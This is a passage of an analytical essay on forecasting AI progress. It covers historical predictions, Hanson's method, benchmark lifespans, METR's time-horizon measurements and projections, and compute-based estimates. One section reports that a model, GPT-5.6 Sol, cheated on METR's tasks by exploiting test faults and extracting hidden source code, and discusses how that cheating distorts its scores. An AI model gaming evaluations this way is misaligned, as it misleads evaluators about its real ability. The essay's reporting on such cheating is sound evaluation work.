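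For example, he gave his Atari forecast 80% and marked it as true, so it contributes only 0.04. If he had limited it to systems with about as much computing power as in 2016, then as far as he knew, it would have failed and contributed 0.64. A single forecaster's score over one year can depend heavily on such details.

### Older predictions

Long before these surveys, people gave dates for human-level AI in books, lectures and interviews. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 such predictions and found that they contradicted each other considerably. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and predictions that had already failed looked much the same as those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala thought there was good reason to expect this, because people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether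 they were right, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait too long to find out.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace later found that this result came from a mistake in handling the data, and they agreed. The clustering of dates does not depend on that comparison, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. People who expect AI in two centuries are rarely asked for their predictions, and publishers may prefer dates that readers will live to see. Published predictions alone therefore can't show how much of the clustering reflects what forecasters believed and how much reflects which predictions were chosen for publication.

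### Asking how far a field has come

The economist Robin Hanson proposed asking researchers about the past instead. People who have worked in one area for twenty years know how much it has improved, even if they have no idea when it will be finished. He asked experienced researchers what fraction of the distance to human ability their area had covered in that time. If someone has worked for t years and seen a fraction f of the distance covered, then at the same pace

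years remaining = t × (1 − f) / f

Hanson's typical answers were 5–10% in twenty years, which gives between 180 and 380 more years.

Grace and colleagues put a similar question to their much larger panel in 2023, and the median result was 19 years. That is close to the 24 years from asking directly about every task, and far from the 93 years for every occupation. Hanson had collected his answers informally about a decade earlier, before most of the advances in neural networks, so both sets of answers may have been honest reports of what people had seen. But the method produced estimates of centuries in one decade and 19 years in the next, so it does not remove the effect of changing moods.

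The formula is very sensitive to f. After ten years in a field, a researcher who thinks it has covered 10% of the distance would forecast 90 more years, while one who thinks it has covered 40% would forecast 15. Nobody can measure that fraction, because it requires knowing how much work is left. In self-driving cars, engineers found new kinds of failure as they fixed the old ones, so early estimates of f would have been too high.

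If progress is speeding up, assuming a steady pace causes an error in the other direction. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said it had been faster in the first. Part of this difference may arise because respondents remember recent work better, a bias that also affects lists of famous events.

The 19-year figure is also a median of projections for single areas of AI. Half the projections were longer, and machines can't do every task until the slowest necessary area reaches human level. Even if every researcher had judged their own area perfectly, human-level AI in general would arrive later than the median, perhaps much later.

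## Projecting benchmark scores and task lengths

Hanson's method depends on a fraction that nobody can measure. Many recent forecasts use something measurable, projecting scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) instead of counting famous events. Each new model can add a data point, so forecasters no longer wait years for the next one. But models now improve so fast that a benchmark can stop being useful before it has produced much of a trend.

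### How long a test lasts

A test's lifespan runs from its launch to saturation. Three recent tests did not last long:

| Test | Launch | Saturation | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test | July 2025 | September 2026 | About 14 months |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1, a set of software tasks | January 2026 | May 2026 | Just over 3 months |
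| ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles | March 2026 | September 2026, on one way of running it | Under 6 months |

Two of the three end dates are debatable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but with supporting software that rival developers could not use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026). With the test's neutral software it scored 62.7%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. METR warned in May that its tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably, but its progress report for February had already described them as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026).

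Short benchmark lifespans suggest fast progress, but they also depend on which tasks designers choose. One of the main developers of the time-horizon method explains that designers mostly pick tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years (METR, 2026). A test designed that way should last one or two years, however fast the field is moving. If designers aim a little lower, or can't afford harder tasks, lifespans shrink without any change in the pace of AI. Companies can also train models on any kind of task that a computer can mark, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks.

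The sample has the same bias as a list of crossing times, because it leaves out tests that models still fail, which have no lifespan yet. It also contains only three lifespans (14, 3 and 6 months, in order of launch), too few to establish a trend.

Chess ratings stayed useful for more than thirty years because programs played each other, so the opposition improved along with them. A fixed set of tasks doesn't get harder as programs improve, so to keep a trend going, someone has to add harder tasks and put the old and new ones on the same scale.

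### Turning scores into hours

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and defined a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody has a usable time, a researcher estimates one. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

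p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β controls how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. The equation is the Elo formula with tasks as the opponents. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, a model should complete 75% of two-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour ones.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. It is often misread as the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The model's success rate at that length averages about 50%, but it varies widely between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

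In January 2026, METR (2026) published these values, among others:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially,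 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### A projection to one working month

Opus 4.6 is a better starting point than Mythos Preview, because its horizon is within the range that the older tasks cover. A common target is 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. If the horizon doubles at a constant rate,

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

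The target is 13.9 times the current horizon, which is 3.8 doublings. METR's January analysis gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go:

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | January 2027 |

The choice of window alone moves the date by 13 months. An error in the starting value usually matters less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is half the measured value, the date is one doubling time later, or three months on the fastest trend and six and a half on the slowest.

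A longer record gives a better estimate of the slope only if the rate has stayed the same, and a hindcast suggests that it hasn't. The 2025 paper reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019, though it noted that progress might have sped up from 2024. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, a seven-month doubling time predicts about three hours a year later, but Opus 4.6's horizon was four times that.

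The next step, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 ten weeks later, is harder to judge. The fastest of the three rates gives a horizon of 9.4 hours and the slowest gives 6.9, so the fast rate came closer to the measured 12 hours. But about 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR (2026) left those out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7.2 hours, close to the slow rate's figure. Anthropic, which makes the model, said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the difference mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

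Whether the faster rate will last depends on what caused it. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the company's own capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, which could sustain the faster pace. But it warned that this share was very uncertain, that the index measures performance on easily checked tasks, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

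Faster growth in spending and other inputs also appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. DeepMind's budget posed the same problem for Go forecasters.

Forecasters who expect a continuing speedup sometimes make each doubling shorter than the last. Suppose the first takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time. The projected date for a 167-hour horizon then moves only two months earlier, to April 2027. But infinitely many doublings now fit into 1,310 days, so the projected horizon becomes infinite in September 2029, as with the shrinking-gap rule. With a constant doubling time, it would be about six working years by then. METR reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing the setting that controls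 this effect can move the projected arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### Near the edge of the test

The projected horizon of 167 hours is also more than five times as long as any task in Time Horizon 1.1, none of which takes longer than 30 hours. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks are expected to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

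The task lengths are noisy. METR found that about 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which makes the best models look better than they are. One correction would cut these models' time horizons by roughly 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

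Fitting the curve adds its own errors. Until March 2026, METR's procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves, which overstated the best models' time horizons. Fixing this reduced recent values by up to 20%. Models also occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the curve, which can raise the estimated horizon. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

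Changing the tasks affects the slope as well. When METR removed 15 tasks and added 73 for Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over 3.8 doublings, that difference moves the projected date for a 167-hour time horizon more than four months earlier.

Cheating caused the largest discrepancy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

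| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. A model had already passed the 167-hour threshold in June 2026 under the last rule, while Sol was slightly behind Opus 4.6 under the first. Treating successful cheating as real ability would be a mistake, but treating every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly.

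METR fell back on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend to judge how capable Sol was, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. That was reasonable, but because METR judged Sol partly by the trend, Sol isn't independent evidence that the trend continues.

Some critics think the intervals are too wide even for ordinary comparisons. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially. The objection is partly right. All models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every score together, and the difference between two models is less uncertain than their separate intervals suggest. The long-run slope is more certain still, because the horizons range from seconds to hours. An error of a factor of two hardly affects a trend spanning several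 orders of magnitude, but it can easily hide a change in the growth rate over six months.

### Success four times out of five

Half the time is a low standard for work that anyone depends on, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 in the curve gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, this is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel had expected about that much by the end of 2026. Reaching 167 hours would take another 5.8 doublings. At 131 days each, they would finish around the middle of 2028, a year later than the date for the 50% horizon.

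METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so requiring 80% success mostly delays the projected date. But both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and its 80% horizon can fall.

Time horizons at higher success rates can't currently be measured. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and the tasks would have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Rare failures were also hard to measure in driverless cars.

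### Real work at OpenAI

OpenAI has published its agents' success rates on tasks its own researchers gave them. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that between March and autumn 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's curve can turn these percentages into horizons. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, the curve through the two points gives:

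| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These estimates are rough because only two points determine the curve and most of the horizons lie outside the range of the data. Even so, 2.2 hours is far below the 16 hours or more that Mythos Preview had reached on METR's tasks by May. The agents' 50% horizon still grew quickly, doubling about every five months, which falls between METR's two slower rates, but their 80% horizon barely changed.

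Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the well-known charts are wrong about both the level and the pace of progress. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR's testers are skilled but new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark-based estimates would be about three or four times longer than his.

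His point about the level therefore still holds, though the gap is smaller than in the headline figures. His claim about the pace depends on the 80% horizon and, in his comparison, on the few months from June to October. OpenAI also warned that its staff may have changed what they asked for as the agents improved. If researchers hand over harder work whenever a model gets better, its success rate will understate the improvement. The rates vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs and serves models, so a change in the mix could easily produce a false trend.

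### What a score means

METR's note defends time horizons as a way to turn test results into a unit people understand and to show how fast models are improving at software and research tasks. Supporters of the method don't claim that a model with a 167-hour horizon could replace an employee for a month. The note still supports the original extrapolation, which reached 167 hours in 2030. Extending the slope since 2019 from Opus 4.6 gives February 2028, because models were already well ahead of that extrapolation when that model came out.

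*If Anyone Builds It* objects that nobody knows what height on such a line corresponds to an important change in the world. Time horizons are less open to this objection than perplexity is, since everyone has some idea of what a person can do in a month. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most projects that last for months involve other people. METR can't say whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's feedback or without any, because none of its tasks include such feedback.

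Time horizons don't transfer well between kinds of work either. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that even the software tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. A consistent bias in the human times would shift the whole line without changing its slope. Contrived tasks are a more serious problem, because models could be improving faster on them than on ordinary work.

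Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, suggests using extrapolation only for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For other tasks, he suggests judging their inherent difficulty from how much computing the human brain needs for them and how much training data exists. He points to a 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or making pictures. A forecaster extrapolating from the abilities on that list would have missed most of what mattered by 2025.

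His own estimate starts from a brain that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. AI developers already have that much computing power, so the missing piece is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He puts the computing needed to find one somewhere between what people have already spent, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit for what evolution could have used. If each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to be enough, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is

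3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

or 16% with the lower starting point. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The calculation is much less precise than it looks. Lowering the upper limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ would raise the 20% to 30%, and the argument doesn't establish that each factor of ten is equally likely. Erdil's examples of failed extrapolation also don't quite match the method he is arguing against, because those forecasters extrapolated from a description of the kinds of thing AI could do, while METR extrapolates a measured quantity.

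His predictions about which tasks AI would automate first have been more accurate. In March 2025 he argued that scientific reasoning should be relatively exposed to automation, because people are probably less efficient at it than at seeing and moving. AI's success with research mathematics in 2026 fits that argument.

The two approaches differ most clearly on tasks that models still fail completely. METR (2026) chose five separate tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about arguments. In the November round, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Extrapolation can't predict when models will gain that ability, because scores that have always been zero show no trend to extend.
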